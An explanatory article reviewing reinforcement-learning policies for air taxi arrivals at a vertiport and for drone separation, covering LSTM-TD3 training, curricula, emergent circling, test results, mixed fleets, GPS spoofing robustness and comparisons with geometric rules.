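An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length, but the number of aircraft changes whenever one enters or lands. Waltz and colleagues solve this with a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates a memory after each. They use a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which has learned "gates" that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new item to add.

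The network contains two such loops. The first runs over the other aircraft, from the farthest to the nearest, making one pass per aircraft and compressing them all into a summary of fixed size. The nearest comes last so that no later aircraft can overwrite its information. The second loop runs over time and combines the summaries for the current second and the two before it. This history can reveal a turn and helps to smooth out errors in measured positions. The final layer turns the result into a number between −1 and 1.

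The 2023 ship paper limited the history to two seconds to save computation, and Waltz and Okhrin had already reported very good performance with a history that short. Neither loop needs much computing power after training. *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* reports that computing a command takes a few milliseconds.

The training algorithm is called LSTM-TD3. As *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, it adds LSTM layers to the actor and critic of an older algorithm, TD3. LSTM-TD3 has two critics, and training moves both of their estimates towards this target:

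y = r + γ × min(Q₁(o′, a′), Q₂(o′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and a′ is the action the actor chooses there, with a little random noise added. Taking the lower estimate matters because the actor learns to choose actions that the critics rate highly. Otherwise, if one critic overrated a dangerous turn, the actor would learn to make it. The algorithm also updates the actor half as often as the critics, which gives their estimates time to settle.

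The trained actor is deterministic, so the same observations always produce the same turn. This makes it possible to replay an incident exactly in simulation.

### Training on one aircraft's experience

Training runs for two million one-second steps, or about 23 days of simulated flight, split into episodes of at most 250 steps. The aircraft start anywhere around the edge of the circle, not only at the four gates, at speeds between 10 and 16 m/s. Their initial headings are 20° to 45° to one side of the centre.

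During training, all the aircraft use the current version of the network, but the network learns from the experience of only one, the "main agent", which the simulator picks at random. No aircraft may land during the first 200 steps. The main agent then receives the landing signal and has 50 steps to reach the zone, so in a full episode 80% of its experience is of waiting and 20% is of landing.

A full episode with 25 aircraft produces 6,250 aircraft-seconds, and only 50 of them, or 0.8%, involve a landing signal. If training used every aircraft's experience, the network could do well on nearly all the data without learning to land.

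The drawback is that training differs from operation. Training picks the main agent at random instead of using the nearest-first rule, so the network practises landing from many positions, including some from which it must cross other traffic. This is useful if an operator later changes the rule. But each episode ends when the main agent reaches the landing zone, so the network never trains on the signal passing from one aircraft to the next.

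The training data also shift over time. The algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from random samples. Under the settings in the 2023 ship paper, the buffer holds 500,000 steps, and new ones replace the oldest. The policy improves during training, so some stored steps show intruders following an older, worse version of it.

### Why the traffic has to build up slowly

Training uses curriculum learning, which starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. Each episode has 3 to 8 aircraft for the first million steps, 8 to 15 for the next half million, and 15 to 25 for the last half million. Waltz and colleagues trained ten networks this way, and the networks improved steadily before levelling off after about 1.5 million steps. When training started with 25 aircraft from the first step, the networks made no meaningful progress.

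They attribute the failure to the complexity of the early scenarios. A rough calculation suggests how this might work. An untrained network turns at random, so the aircraft are scattered more or less evenly. A circle with a radius of 100 m covers 1/64 of the airspace, so with 24 other aircraft in the air, the chance that at least one is within 100 m of the ownship is 1 − (63/64)²⁴, or about 31%. With four others, it is about 6%. When there are 24 others, the ownship collects penalties whichever way it turns, so its reward is a poor guide to whether the turn was good. With four, a sensible turn often leads to a long stretch without penalties, so training can reinforce that turn.

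Dense traffic caused similar trouble in another air taxi study, *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), in which aircraft follow fixed routes and change only their speed. Training settled after 30,000 episodes with at most six flights per 200 seconds at each bottleneck, but took up to 120,000 with eight. With no limit, training failed, and penalties for near mid-air collisions made up most of the result. According to the study, heavy traffic can push training towards two bad solutions. Either all the aircraft hold in the air forever, or they collide on purpose, because each second of flight adds a small penalty and a collision ends the flight. The arrival study prevents the second by continuing episodes after an accident.

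That study kept its training traffic manageable by delaying departures. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) also uses a curriculum, changing the traffic density, the reward weights and the conditions for ending an episode as training proceeds, and reports more stable training. In the 2023 air taxi study, networks trained in heavy traffic generally coped with light traffic, but networks trained in light traffic did not always cope with heavy traffic. This supports ending the curriculum with the most crowded stage.

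### How a common direction emerged

To see how the behaviour developed, Waltz and colleagues saved one of the ten networks at four points and gave each version the same task of bringing in 30 aircraft.

At the start of training, the aircraft turned at random, with a slight tendency to the right. After 100,000 steps, they flew small holding loops near their entry gates. This kept them in the airspace and out of the landing zone, but new arrivals kept flying into the loops, and incidents were frequent. After 500,000 steps, the flow looked much like the final one, though aircraft still bunched together and sometimes entered the landing zone without the signal. The 100,000-step and 500,000-step versions had trained with no more than eight aircraft, so some of their trouble with 30 may have come from unfamiliar crowding. With the fully trained network, aircraft flew clockwise around the vertiport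 in a loose ring and left it to land when their signal came. The network avoided most, but not all, conflicts in simulation.

The reward has no term for circling, but aircraft that circle in the same direction can still score well. Two aircraft flying the same way round a ring at the same speed stay the same distance apart, whereas in opposite directions they would meet twice every lap. A large ring also needs little turning. At 13 m/s, a circle with a radius of 600 m requires a turn of 1.2° a second and incurs a comfort penalty of 0.004 a second before weighting, compared with 1 for the tightest possible loop. Speed differences make circling harder, because an aircraft at 16 m/s gains 360 m a minute on one at 10 m/s and has to pass it.

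The direction is arbitrary. Waltz and colleagues found that some training runs produced clockwise traffic and others anticlockwise, depending on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. They saw no difference in efficiency between the two, because the problem is symmetric. If every aircraft follows the mirror image of a clockwise policy, the traffic flows anticlockwise but all the distances and rewards stay the same. The reward therefore can't favour either direction, and small chance differences early in training determine which one the aircraft learn.

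This does no harm as long as every aircraft carries the same network, and sharing a network even helps. In the earlier head-on encounter, with a 50 m offset, each aircraft has the other slightly to the right of its nose, so if their remaining inputs also match, both make the same turn. If both turn left by 10°, they pass about 115 m apart. If both turn right, they pass within about 20 m, which training penalises heavily. If one turns left and the other right, both move to the same side and still pass 50 m apart. Two different networks can make the mistake of turning in opposite directions in a symmetric encounter, but two copies of one network can't.

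Speed control requires more coordination. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* considers two aircraft about to merge onto one route. They resolve the conflict if either one speeds up and the other slows down, but stay in conflict if both do the same. To give the two aircraft different roles, the study let each react only to traffic ahead of it, which also made training easier.

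Research on other tasks gives mixed evidence on whether networks from different training runs would work together. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) found that agents that train with copies of themselves can settle on conventions incompatible with those of other groups. In simulated combat and pursuit tasks, *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) mixed agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds, and the mixed teams generally did worse than the original ones. But in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five different seeds did about as well together as with copies of themselves. Roads may explain the difference, since lanes already determine much of what drivers would otherwise need a convention for.

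The open circle around the vertiport has no lanes, so if one operator's aircraft circled clockwise and another's anticlockwise, they would repeatedly meet head-on, closing at 26 m/s. A vertiport that accepts both operators would have to prescribe a direction, as conventional holding patterns do. An operator whose aircraft circle the wrong way could mirror the policy without retraining the network, by reversing the sign of every direction and heading difference in the input and of the turn in the output. But even when aircraft flown by two different networks circle the same way, they may differ in how they overtake or which one gives way, and only tests with mixed traffic would reveal that.

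## How well has the learned arrival policy performed in tests?

Nobody has yet published a test of the arrival policy in mixed traffic. *Self-organized arrival system for urban air mobility* (Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz, 2024), a preprint of the arrival study, selected one of the ten trained networks and used it in every aircraft. This is a sensible choice because an operator would also install one network, but the results can't show how often the same training would produce a worse one.

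The simplest test scenario had three waves of four aircraft, 30 seconds apart. In each wave, one aircraft entered through each gate and headed for the centre at 13 m/s. The aircraft joined a clockwise flow and stayed more than 300 m apart, three times the distance that counts as an incident. The conditions were easy, though. No aircraft had to overtake another, because all flew at the same speed, and there were only twelve. Twelve aircraft spaced evenly around a ring with a radius of 600 m are about 310 m apart, whereas 25 would be about 150 m apart.

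### Accidents near the gates

In the main simulation study, an aircraft appears at a random gate every 15 seconds, at a speed between 10 and 16 m/s and with a heading up to 20° away from the centre. Waltz and colleagues list five traffic levels (5, 10, 15, 25 and 30 aircraft) and say they ran each 30 times, which makes 150 runs. But they report 180 runs and mention accidents with "20 or more" aircraft, so there was probably a sixth level with 20.

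Accidents, in which two aircraft came within 10 m of each other, occurred in 8 of the 180 runs, or 4.4%. All eight runs had at least 20 aircraft. If three of the six traffic levels had at least 20 aircraft, the accident rate at those levels was 8 in 90 runs, or about one in 11. Rates of incidents, in which aircraft came within 100 m of each other, stayed in single digits, but the text doesn't give exact figures. Aircraft almost never entered the landing zone without the signal, except in denser traffic.

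Waltz and colleagues traced most incidents to aircraft entering the circle while others were near the gate. An aircraft that appears 80 m from another has already caused an incident before the network first steers it. Some incidents therefore result from the way the simulator adds traffic rather than from the policy.

A repeat of the study added a check on entry. A new arrival can't use a gate if another aircraft is within 300 m of it, and can't enter at all if this rules out all four gates. Incidents fell substantially and there were no accidents, although a few hundred short runs can't show that accidents are rare enough for passenger flights. The check guarantees some time to react. Two aircraft that start 300 m apart and fly straight at each other, each at 13 m/s, take 7.7 seconds to come within 100 m, which is long enough for each to turn by more than 35°.

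The check is a hand-written rule outside the policy, so the accident-free result depends on both. When the rule refuses an aircraft entry, a simulator can delay the aircraft's appearance, but a real aircraft has to wait outside the circle, where something else must keep it apart from the others. Waltz and colleagues leave this to the pre-arrival service.

### Why the aircraft wait so long

The average time between entering the circle and entering the landing zone rose from about 220 seconds with 5 aircraft to over 1,000 seconds with 30. Most of this is time spent queuing for the pad.

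After receiving the landing signal, an aircraft took about 45 seconds on average to reach the landing zone in light traffic and 30 seconds in heavy traffic, when the nearest aircraft was more likely to be close by. Landing takes another 60 seconds, so a full cycle lasts 90 to 105 seconds. A new aircraft arrives every 15 seconds, which is six to seven times as fast as they can land.

If f is the time from signal to landing zone and n the number of aircraft, the average time in the airspace should be:

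T = f + (n − 1)/2 × (60 + f − 15)

Aircraft arrive 15 seconds apart but enter the landing zone 60 + f seconds apart, so each one in the queue waits 45 + f seconds longer than the one before it.

| Aircraft | Signal to landing zone | Landing cycle | Calculated average | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 s | 105 s | 225 s | about 220 s |
| 30 | 30 s | 90 s | 1,118 s | over 1,000 s |

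The close match suggests that avoiding other traffic hardly delays the landings. But the average is a poor measure of how well the policy steers, because any controller that kept the pad equally busy would produce nearly the same number.

The average also does not show the longest waits. With 30 aircraft and a 90-second cycle, the last one enters the landing zone 2,640 seconds after the first arrival. All the aircraft have arrived by 435 seconds, so the last to land has been circling for at least 2,205 seconds, or about 37 minutes. The nearest-first rule does not prevent that aircraft from being one with little charge left.

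By the same arithmetic, about five aircraft have entered the landing zone when the 30th arrives, which leaves about 25 flying in the circle. This is also the largest number used in training, so even the busiest test probably did not go far beyond the traffic density the network had learned to handle.

A cycle of 90 to 105 seconds allows 34 to 40 landings an hour. The 60-second landing time alone would allow 60, but the pad is idle while the next aircraft flies in. Giving the signal 30 seconds earlier would remove most of this idle time and, with 30 aircraft, reduce the average time in the airspace from about 1,118 to 683 seconds. The network might not need retraining, but the rule would have to predict the flight time well enough to prevent an aircraft from entering an occupied zone.

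The lost capacity could matter in a busy city. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) estimates peak traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. It assumes that each vertiport serves 500 passengers an hour with four-passenger aircraft, which it translates into two take-offs or landings a minute. If half are landings, each vertiport must handle 60 landings an hour, which a single pad could do only with almost no idle time.

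### Position errors and clustered arrivals

Waltz and colleagues also tested the network with the gate check on and random errors in the aircraft's positions. The errors had standard deviations of 10, 20 and 100 m. They count this robustness analysis as part of the policy's validation, but how reassuring it is depends on the kind of error.

In the earlier head-on example, each aircraft has the other 400 m ahead and 50 m to the right, so both should turn left. If each aircraft's sideways position has an independent, normally distributed error, the error in their relative position is √2 times as large. The chance that a single reading places the other aircraft on the wrong side is then about 0.02% if each aircraft's error has a standard deviation of 10 m, 4% for 20 m and 36% for 100 m. A wrong reading could make both aircraft turn right, towards each other.

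In the tests, the errors were independent from one second to the next, so a better reading was likely to follow a bad one, and the network could use its short memory to average out some of the error. Errors in satellite positioning can last much longer. For example, a signal reflected by a building can shift an aircraft's apparent position in the same direction for many seconds. Averaging three readings then helps little, because all three contain nearly the same error. A network that works with rapidly changing errors of 20 m could still fail with a constant error of the same size.

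Another test changed the timing of arrivals. In the main study, air taxis arrive at regular intervals, whereas real traffic bunches up. In a Poisson process, a standard model for independent random arrivals, 28% of gaps are shorter than 5 seconds when arrivals average one every 15 seconds. Waltz and colleagues used a clustered version of this model and showed the result in two animated runs.

Two runs can illustrate how the traffic behaves but are far too few to estimate an accident rate. Even if one run in 11 had an accident, as in the busy runs without the gate check, there would be an 83% chance of seeing no accidents in two runs. Clustered arrivals deserve a larger study because most problems in the main simulations occurred at the gates, and clustering puts more aircraft there at once.

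### Five drones and one laptop

In Waltz and colleagues' physical test, the five small quadcopters started evenly spaced, kept a safe distance and entered the landing zone one after another. The researchers had trained the network only in simulation, and they adapted it to the smaller circle by changing the constants that scale its inputs, without retraining it.

This shows that the network's commands can guide real vehicles that don't follow them perfectly, but it doesn't test decentralised operation. Cameras around the room measured every drone's position, and one laptop ran the policy for all five and sent out the results. No drone had to detect another, broadcast its own position or handle a missing message. Two drones also couldn't have conflicting estimates of which was closer to the vertiport, because the laptop had all the positions.

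The test did not reproduce the simulated aircraft's turning limits either. At 0.15 m/s, turning 5° a second gives a radius of 1.7 m, larger than the 1.2 m radius of the test circle. To stay inside, the drones must have turned at least 7° a second. This is easy for a quadcopter, which can move in any direction without turning its nose first, but an aircraft flying on its wing has to bank and follow a curve.

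Choi and colleagues' 2025 flight test has similar limitations. Three drones of the same type passed through two shared waypoints and then flew to separate landing positions. Each had its own copy of a learned policy, combined with a separate safety filter, but all the copies ran on one laptop and used positions from a motion-capture system. Choi and colleagues list the lack of onboard sensing as a limitation and say they did not analyse the effect of limited communication range. A more informative experiment would put a computer and a radio on every drone and delay or drop some messages.

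### From a camera drone to an air taxi

Scale is a problem in the other direction too. An aircraft flying at speed v and turning at rate ω, in radians per second, follows a circle of radius:

r = v / ω

The simulated camera drone, flying at 13 m/s, has a minimum turning radius of about 150 m. Choi and colleagues model an air taxi in wing-borne flight with a normal speed of 57 m/s and a maximum turning rate of 0.1 radians a second, which gives a minimum radius of 570 m at that speed. They chose that rate because it produces a sideways acceleration of about half that of gravity, which they assume is the limit passengers would tolerate.

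Such an aircraft hardly fits into the tested airspace. Its tightest full turn is 1,140 m across, but the landing zone is only 600 m from the edge of the airspace, so the aircraft can't fly a holding loop on one side of the vertiport. It could circle around the vertiport, but even at the edge, 800 m from the centre, this would use 71% of its maximum turning rate. The camera drone needs only 19% and can use the rest to avoid other traffic.

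Flying more slowly reduces the turning radius, but the air taxi in Choi and colleagues' model can't fly slower than 30 m/s. At that speed and the same turning rate, the radius is 300 m. Slowing from 57 to 30 m/s at the model's maximum deceleration of 1 m/s² takes 27 seconds and about 1,170 m, nearly twice the distance from the gate to the landing zone. The arrival policy doesn't control speed, so another system would have to slow the aircraft before it reaches the circle. Below 30 m/s, the rotors would have to carry some of the weight, which would take considerably more power.

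A larger circular airspace would solve the turning problem. Its radius would have to be about 3.1 km to keep the same ratio of turning radius to airspace radius. The flight from gate to landing zone would then take about 40 seconds, compared with 46 for the camera drone, so the network's task would have similar proportions. Changing the input constants might be enough to adapt the network, as in the drone test. But the airspace would cover about 29 km² of the city instead of 2 km², and might overlap with that of a neighbouring vertiport. Waltz and colleagues name deployment on full-scale eVTOL aircraft as a next step.

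### Compared with what?

Waltz and colleagues compare the trained network with earlier versions of itself, but not with a central scheduler or a conventional method of avoiding conflicts. It is therefore unclear whether learning made arrivals safer or faster than a simpler method would have.

*Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026) describes a central controller trained to guide ten drones towards a common point before their final approach. It compares the controller with no conflict avoidance and with Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a geometric method that needs no training. With MVP, each drone predicts its closest point of approach to an intruder and makes the smallest change in velocity that would keep it out of the intruder's protected zone. In the head-on example, where the aircraft would pass 50 m apart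 in 15 seconds, one of them would have to turn by about 14° to increase that distance to 100 m.

The learned controller reduced intrusions into protected zones compared with doing nothing, but MVP was safer because the learned controller did badly in a few unusual scenarios. The learned controller finished the scenarios faster than MVP because it sped the drones up on the way to the merging point.

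The comparison was not entirely fair to the learned central controller. It could issue commands only every 50 seconds, partly to allow for communication delays, while MVP acted every 10 seconds. One of the two training algorithms also failed to settle on a stable policy, and Vlaskin and colleagues did not tune either extensively. Their result therefore doesn't show how the decentralised arrival policy would do against MVP. But both studies use the BlueSky air traffic simulator, so someone could run that comparison without building much new software.

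Choi and colleagues compare several learned policies in simulated air taxi traffic. In one scenario, eight aircraft from different routes merge into a single corridor towards San Francisco, with a required separation of 1,500 feet (457 m). When training included the safety filter and a penalty for letting several aircraft get close at once, travel time averaged 451 seconds, and aircraft were too close in 0.021% of the recorded data. With a policy trained without either, travel time averaged 676 seconds, and aircraft were too close in 0.055% of the data. The safer policy was also faster, so separation and efficiency need not conflict. However, the scenario ends in a corridor rather than at a landing pad, and it too lacks a central scheduler for comparison.

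The 2024 tests also did not include wind. Mohapatra and colleagues' planner accounts for it by adding the part of the wind that blows along an aircraft's path to its airspeed. By the same calculation, an arriving aircraft with an airspeed of 13 m/s would have a ground speed of 18 m/s in a 5 m/s tailwind and 8 m/s in a 5 m/s headwind, both outside the range of 10 to 16 m/s used in training. The aircraft would also drift 360 m during its tightest full turn, which takes 72 seconds. The network receives new positions every second and might correct for the drift, but the published tests do not show whether it can.

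The simulated aircraft also stay at one altitude, so the tests don't cover climbing or descending to avoid a conflict, or conflicts with traffic changing altitude. Every aircraft in the circle follows the policy. A police helicopter crossing the airspace, or an air taxi whose controls have failed, would not join the clockwise flow or turn away as the other aircraft did in training. If it did not broadcast its position, the network would have no input for it.

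## How do learned separation policies cope with denser traffic, mixed fleets and false positions?

Most research on learned separation concerns aircraft flying along routes. Unlike the arrival tests, it covers unfamiliar airspace, aircraft that use a different policy and falsified positions, and it compares learned policies directly with a geometric rule. The aircraft in these studies usually stay on their routes and change only their speed, whereas the arrival policy turns aircraft at constant speed. The training methods and network designs can therefore carry over to arrivals more easily than the manoeuvres or the accident rates.

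This line of work began with airliners. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) gave every aircraft in a simulated sector the same network. Every 12 seconds, the network chose the lowest cruising speed, the highest cruising speed or no change in speed. The aircraft were all Boeing 747s and had to stay 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart. In each run, 30 of them entered on routes that crossed or merged, at random intervals of four, five or six minutes. In 200 runs with crossing routes, an average of 29.99 of the 30 got through without losing separation. The average and spread are consistent with one pair coming too close in one run. No aircraft lost separation in 200 runs with merging routes.

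### Networks that accept any number of aircraft

Brittain and Wei's network received data on only the three nearest relevant aircraft, so a fourth was missing from the input even if it was on a collision course. Another early solution, padding, reserves input slots for a maximum number of aircraft and fills unused slots with placeholder values. A network with ten slots can't accept an eleventh aircraft, as Aziz and Wei (2026) point out in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*.

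The arrival policy's recurrent network has no fixed limit, but it reads the aircraft one after another, so their order matters. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) uses attention instead, which gives each intruder a learned weight. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023), in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, calculate the weights in three steps, where s is a list of numbers describing the ownship and hᵢ a list describing intruder i:

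- score: eᵢ = sᵀWhᵢ
- weight: ηᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)
- summary: c = Σᵢ ηᵢhᵢ

Training determines the matrix W. If three intruders have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The summary has the same length however many intruders there are, and their order does not affect it.

However, the weights always add up to 1, so the summary is an average. Two intruders with nearly identical descriptions produce nearly the same summary as one. A network that relies on this summary alone may therefore have trouble telling a tight group from a single aircraft.

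Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, apply attention in one or more layers. Aziz and Wei's version represents the ownship and each intruder as a separate token, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mix of all the tokens. The network then uses the final ownship token to choose a speed change.

With one layer, the ownship token receives information about each intruder separately. It needs a second layer to receive information about how the intruders relate to one another, for example that two are about to meet, because the intruder tokens contain information about each other only after the first layer.

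### A transformer in unfamiliar airspace

Aziz and Wei trained their network on two routes that crossed at random angles in a circle with a radius of 30 nautical miles. Every second, each aircraft could hold its speed or raise or lower it by 5 knots, and it could slow to a hover. The inputs describe each intruder by its distance, its direction from the ownship's nose and its relative velocity, so rotating the whole airspace does not change them. Aziz and Wei counted a loss of separation when two aircraft were less than 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart, and an NMAC when they were less than 500 feet (152 m) apart.

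They then tested the network on three new layouts and compared it with an earlier network that used attention without a transformer. The table gives averages per run for the one-layer transformer. The time in loss of separation is the total in seconds across all pairs of aircraft.

| Layout | NMACs, attention only | NMACs, transformer | Time in loss of separation, attention only | Time in loss of separation, transformer |
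|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 0.081 | 0.005 | 2,191 s | 1,016 s |
| Three merging routes | 0.005 | 0.001 | 225 s | 30 s |
| Merge followed by an intersection | 0.010 | 0.000 | 556 s | 97 s |
| Random routes | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,486 s | 1,569 s |

The transformer cut the time in loss of separation by more than 80% on both new layouts with fixed merging points. On random routes, the attention-only network did slightly better on this measure, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Aziz and Wei note that being able to change only speed probably limits what any policy can do on random routes. The times for these routes are too low, because the simulator could remove an aircraft that had lost separation if it was able to stop.

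Adding layers did not reduce the average time in loss of separation, which across all four layouts was 678 seconds with one layer, 1,153 with two and 966 with three. Aziz and Wei suggest that the larger networks may have needed more training. Since the one-layer network can't use relations between intruders, its advantage over the attention-only network must have another cause. They suggest the ownship token or the use of several sets of attention weights in parallel, but did not test these separately.

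Denser traffic mainly slowed the aircraft. On the three merging routes, with at most five aircraft in the sector, those controlled by the transformer stayed within 10 knots of their desired speed 83% of the time. With 11 or more, this fell to 57%, and the average time in loss of separation rose from 0.5 to 79 seconds. Aircraft arriving at a vertiport could adjust their speed in the same way only if they could slow down without hovering for long. The times in loss of separation don't apply to these arrivals, because the required separation of 5 nautical miles is more than 11 times the radius of the arrival airspace.

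### When fleets use different policies

The arrival network trained only with copies of itself, but a vertiport may also serve aircraft with other software or none. Brittain and colleagues simulated traffic over New York in which only some aircraft had a learned separation policy, with 29 vertiports and corridors at five altitudes. Aircraft with the policy could change speed or altitude, while the rest followed their original plans regardless of other traffic.

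The risk ratio measures safety as the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the policy divided by the probability without it. When at least 95% of aircraft used the new policy, the risk ratio was 0.05, so the policy prevented about 19 in 20 NMACs. When 75% or fewer used it, an older attention-based policy did better. A policy that works best when nearly all aircraft use it can therefore be the worse choice while only some operators have adopted it.

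In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied two companies that don't share their policies. Each flew ten delivery drones near Dallas, on routes of about 10 km with two merging points and an intersection. The drones changed only their speed, and two drones less than 100 m apart counted as an NMAC. Some fleets used a learned policy with attention, and others used hand-written rules based on traffic ahead, behind and on merging or crossing routes.

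| Drones | Policy of fleet A | Policy of fleet B | NMACs per run | Mission time, A | Mission time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Rules | Rules | 0.53 | 5.05 min | 5.05 min |
| Identical | Learned | Learned | 0.30 | 7.42 min | 7.54 min |
| Identical | Learned | Rules | 0.14 | 5.46 min | 5.02 min |
| B slower | Rules | Rules | 0.77 | 5.88 min | 7.13 min |
| B slower | Learned | Learned | 0.22 | 7.23 min | 8.94 min |
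| B slower | Learned | Rules | 0.006 | 6.58 min | 7.60 min |

Two learned fleets had fewer NMACs than two rule-based fleets, but their missions took almost 50% longer when the drones were identical. Pairing a learned fleet with a rule-based one was both safer and faster than pairing two learned fleets. The rules stayed fixed during training, so the learned policy could adapt to them, whereas two learned policies each had to adapt to one that kept changing.

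When a learned fleet was paired with a rule-based fleet of identical drones, the learned fleet gave way. Its missions took 5.46 minutes, compared with 5.05 when both fleets used rules, while the rule-based fleet's missions became very slightly shorter. If this also happened at vertiports, an operator whose policy adapts to others would bear most of the delay, and its competitors would have little reason to adapt.

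Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that learned policies favour stronger aircraft, but their evidence for this is weaker. Fleet B's drones had a top speed of 30 m/s, compared with 45 m/s for fleet A's, and also accelerated more slowly and detected traffic at shorter range. B's missions took 24% longer than A's with two learned policies, but they also took 21% longer with two sets of rules. Much of the gap may therefore reflect B's slower aircraft. A better measure of fairness would be how much longer each drone takes than it would flying alone.

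The study also does not show how fleets interact when their policies were not trained together. Both learned fleets trained in the same simulation, so each had adapted to the other before the final test. A new operator's aircraft would use a policy that the others had never encountered. The fixed routes also rule out the problem of one fleet circling clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

Even after this joint training, two learned fleets of identical drones had 0.30 NMACs per run, or about one every eight flight hours, all at the merging points. With unequal drones, the results table lists every NMAC at the intersection, although most happened at the merging points according to the text. The location matters for arrivals because a queue for one pad is more like a merge than a crossing.

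### Training against false positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) addresses unreliable positions. Signals reflected by buildings can cause GPS errors of 10 to 60 m, and an attacker can transmit false signals (spoofing). Because drones broadcast their own GPS positions, the ownship may have wrong positions for itself and all the traffic around it.

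Their simulated drones fly along two routes that cross and later merge, and change only their speed. Each second, the simulator replaces the true observation with a false one with probability R. The false observation can shift each aircraft's position by up to 60 m east or west and 60 m north or south, its speed by up to 2 m/s and its heading by up to 5°. If the position errors of two aircraft point in opposite directions, their separation along one axis can be wrong by 120 m, which is more than the 100 m that defines an NMAC in the study.

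Searching for the worst false observation every second would take a lot of computation, so Zongo and colleagues use a shortcut. During training, the critic estimates the future return V from the observation S. Its gradient, ∇V, gives the effect on V of a small change in each input. The false observation is:

S_false = S − κ × sign(∇V(S))

κ is the list of maximum errors, and the formula applies to each input separately. For example, if moving an intruder 1 m east lowers V by 0.002, the formula moves it the full 60 m east, which lowers V by about 0.12. Zongo and colleagues prove that, for a smooth critic, the approximation's error is at most L‖κ‖²/2, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change, so the approximation is most reliable for small position errors.

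The formula searches for the traffic picture that would be worst if true, which tends to make the situation look more dangerous than it is. An attacker who wanted a collision might instead make a dangerous intruder look far away, so the policy may not have trained against the most harmful deception.

Training has two stages. A network first learns from accurate observations, and a second network then learns with up to half of its observations corrupted. The reward always depends on the true positions in the simulator. The second stage adds two penalties, one for choosing differently when the observation is false and one for departing from the first network's choices when the observation is accurate.

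Both penalties were necessary. With only the penalty for inconsistent choices, the policy had many NMACs even with accurate positions. A policy can avoid that penalty by making the same choice whatever it observes, which is useless for keeping aircraft apart. With only the penalty for departing from the first network, performance fell sharply once more than about half of the observations were false.

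Zongo and colleagues also derive a bound on how much corrupted observations can reduce the expected return:

expected loss ≤ γR / (1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B)

γ is the discount factor, and Q_max is the largest size that an action's value can have. B limits the average difference between the policy's choices with true and false observations, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the choices are always the same, B can be zero and so is the loss.

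For other values, the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and B = 0.01, it allows a loss of 4.9 × Q_max. All the rewards in the study are zero or negative, so if Q_max is the largest possible total penalty, no loss can exceed Q_max. With the same γ and R, B would have to be below about 0.0004 for the bound to rule anything out. Even then, the bound would apply to the average return, not the number of collisions.

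In simulations, with 100 runs at each level of corruption, the network trained only on accurate positions had almost no NMACs until about 25% of observations were false, and about 18 per run at 95%. The network trained with false positions had almost none up to about 35%, and about 5 per run at 95%. Training with false positions therefore only modestly raised the share of false observations the network could tolerate, but it considerably reduced the number of NMACs beyond that point.

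Zongo and colleagues corrupted each second's observations independently, as in the arrival policy's noise test, so even with 35% of observations false, there is a 96% chance that at least one of three consecutive observations is accurate. A real spoofer can copy the genuine signal and then gradually shift the reported position away from the true one, leaving the drone with no accurate observations once the shift begins. The researchers expect their method's advantage to shrink in such attacks. They did not model delayed or lost messages, or compare their method with simpler training on random position errors.

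The training method could apply to the arrival network, whose critics also have gradients. But it would not protect the nearest-first landing rule, which an attacker could exploit by making each of two aircraft calculate that it is the closer one.

### When a geometric rule does better

Vlaskin and colleagues found the geometric rule MVP safer than a learned central controller. In *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro (2023) compared MVP with a learned policy that decides separately for each aircraft. This design is closer to the arrival policy than a central controller is.

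MVP changes the ownship's velocity by:

Δv = (R − d) / t

Here R is the required separation, d is the predicted distance at the closest point of approach, and t is the time until then. The change points away from the intruder's predicted position. In the earlier head-on example, the 14° turn corresponds to a sideways speed of 50 / 15.4, or about 3.2 m/s. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) describes a small correction that prevents the new course from grazing the edge of the intruder's protected zone.

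In Ribeiro's training simulations, 576 small drones flew at once over 144 square nautical miles and had to stay at least 50 m apart. The learned policy received data on the four nearest drones and could change heading and speed every second. If no drone manoeuvred, a 20-minute run had about 1,000 conflicts (predicted losses of separation). The learned policy resolved 99.7% of conflicts, but MVP, a geometric method, left fewer actual losses of separation. When both could also change altitude, the learned policy resolved 99.8% and roughly matched MVP. Ribeiro concludes overall that reinforcement learning can't yet outperform geometric methods.

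One reason is that the learned policy was less precise than MVP. It made larger detours, which lengthened the flights and brought the drones into more conflicts. The reward may also have made the policy worse. It subtracted 1 for every loss of separation anywhere in the airspace, so it penalised each drone for distant events that the drone could not have influenced. A local reward might have produced a better policy.

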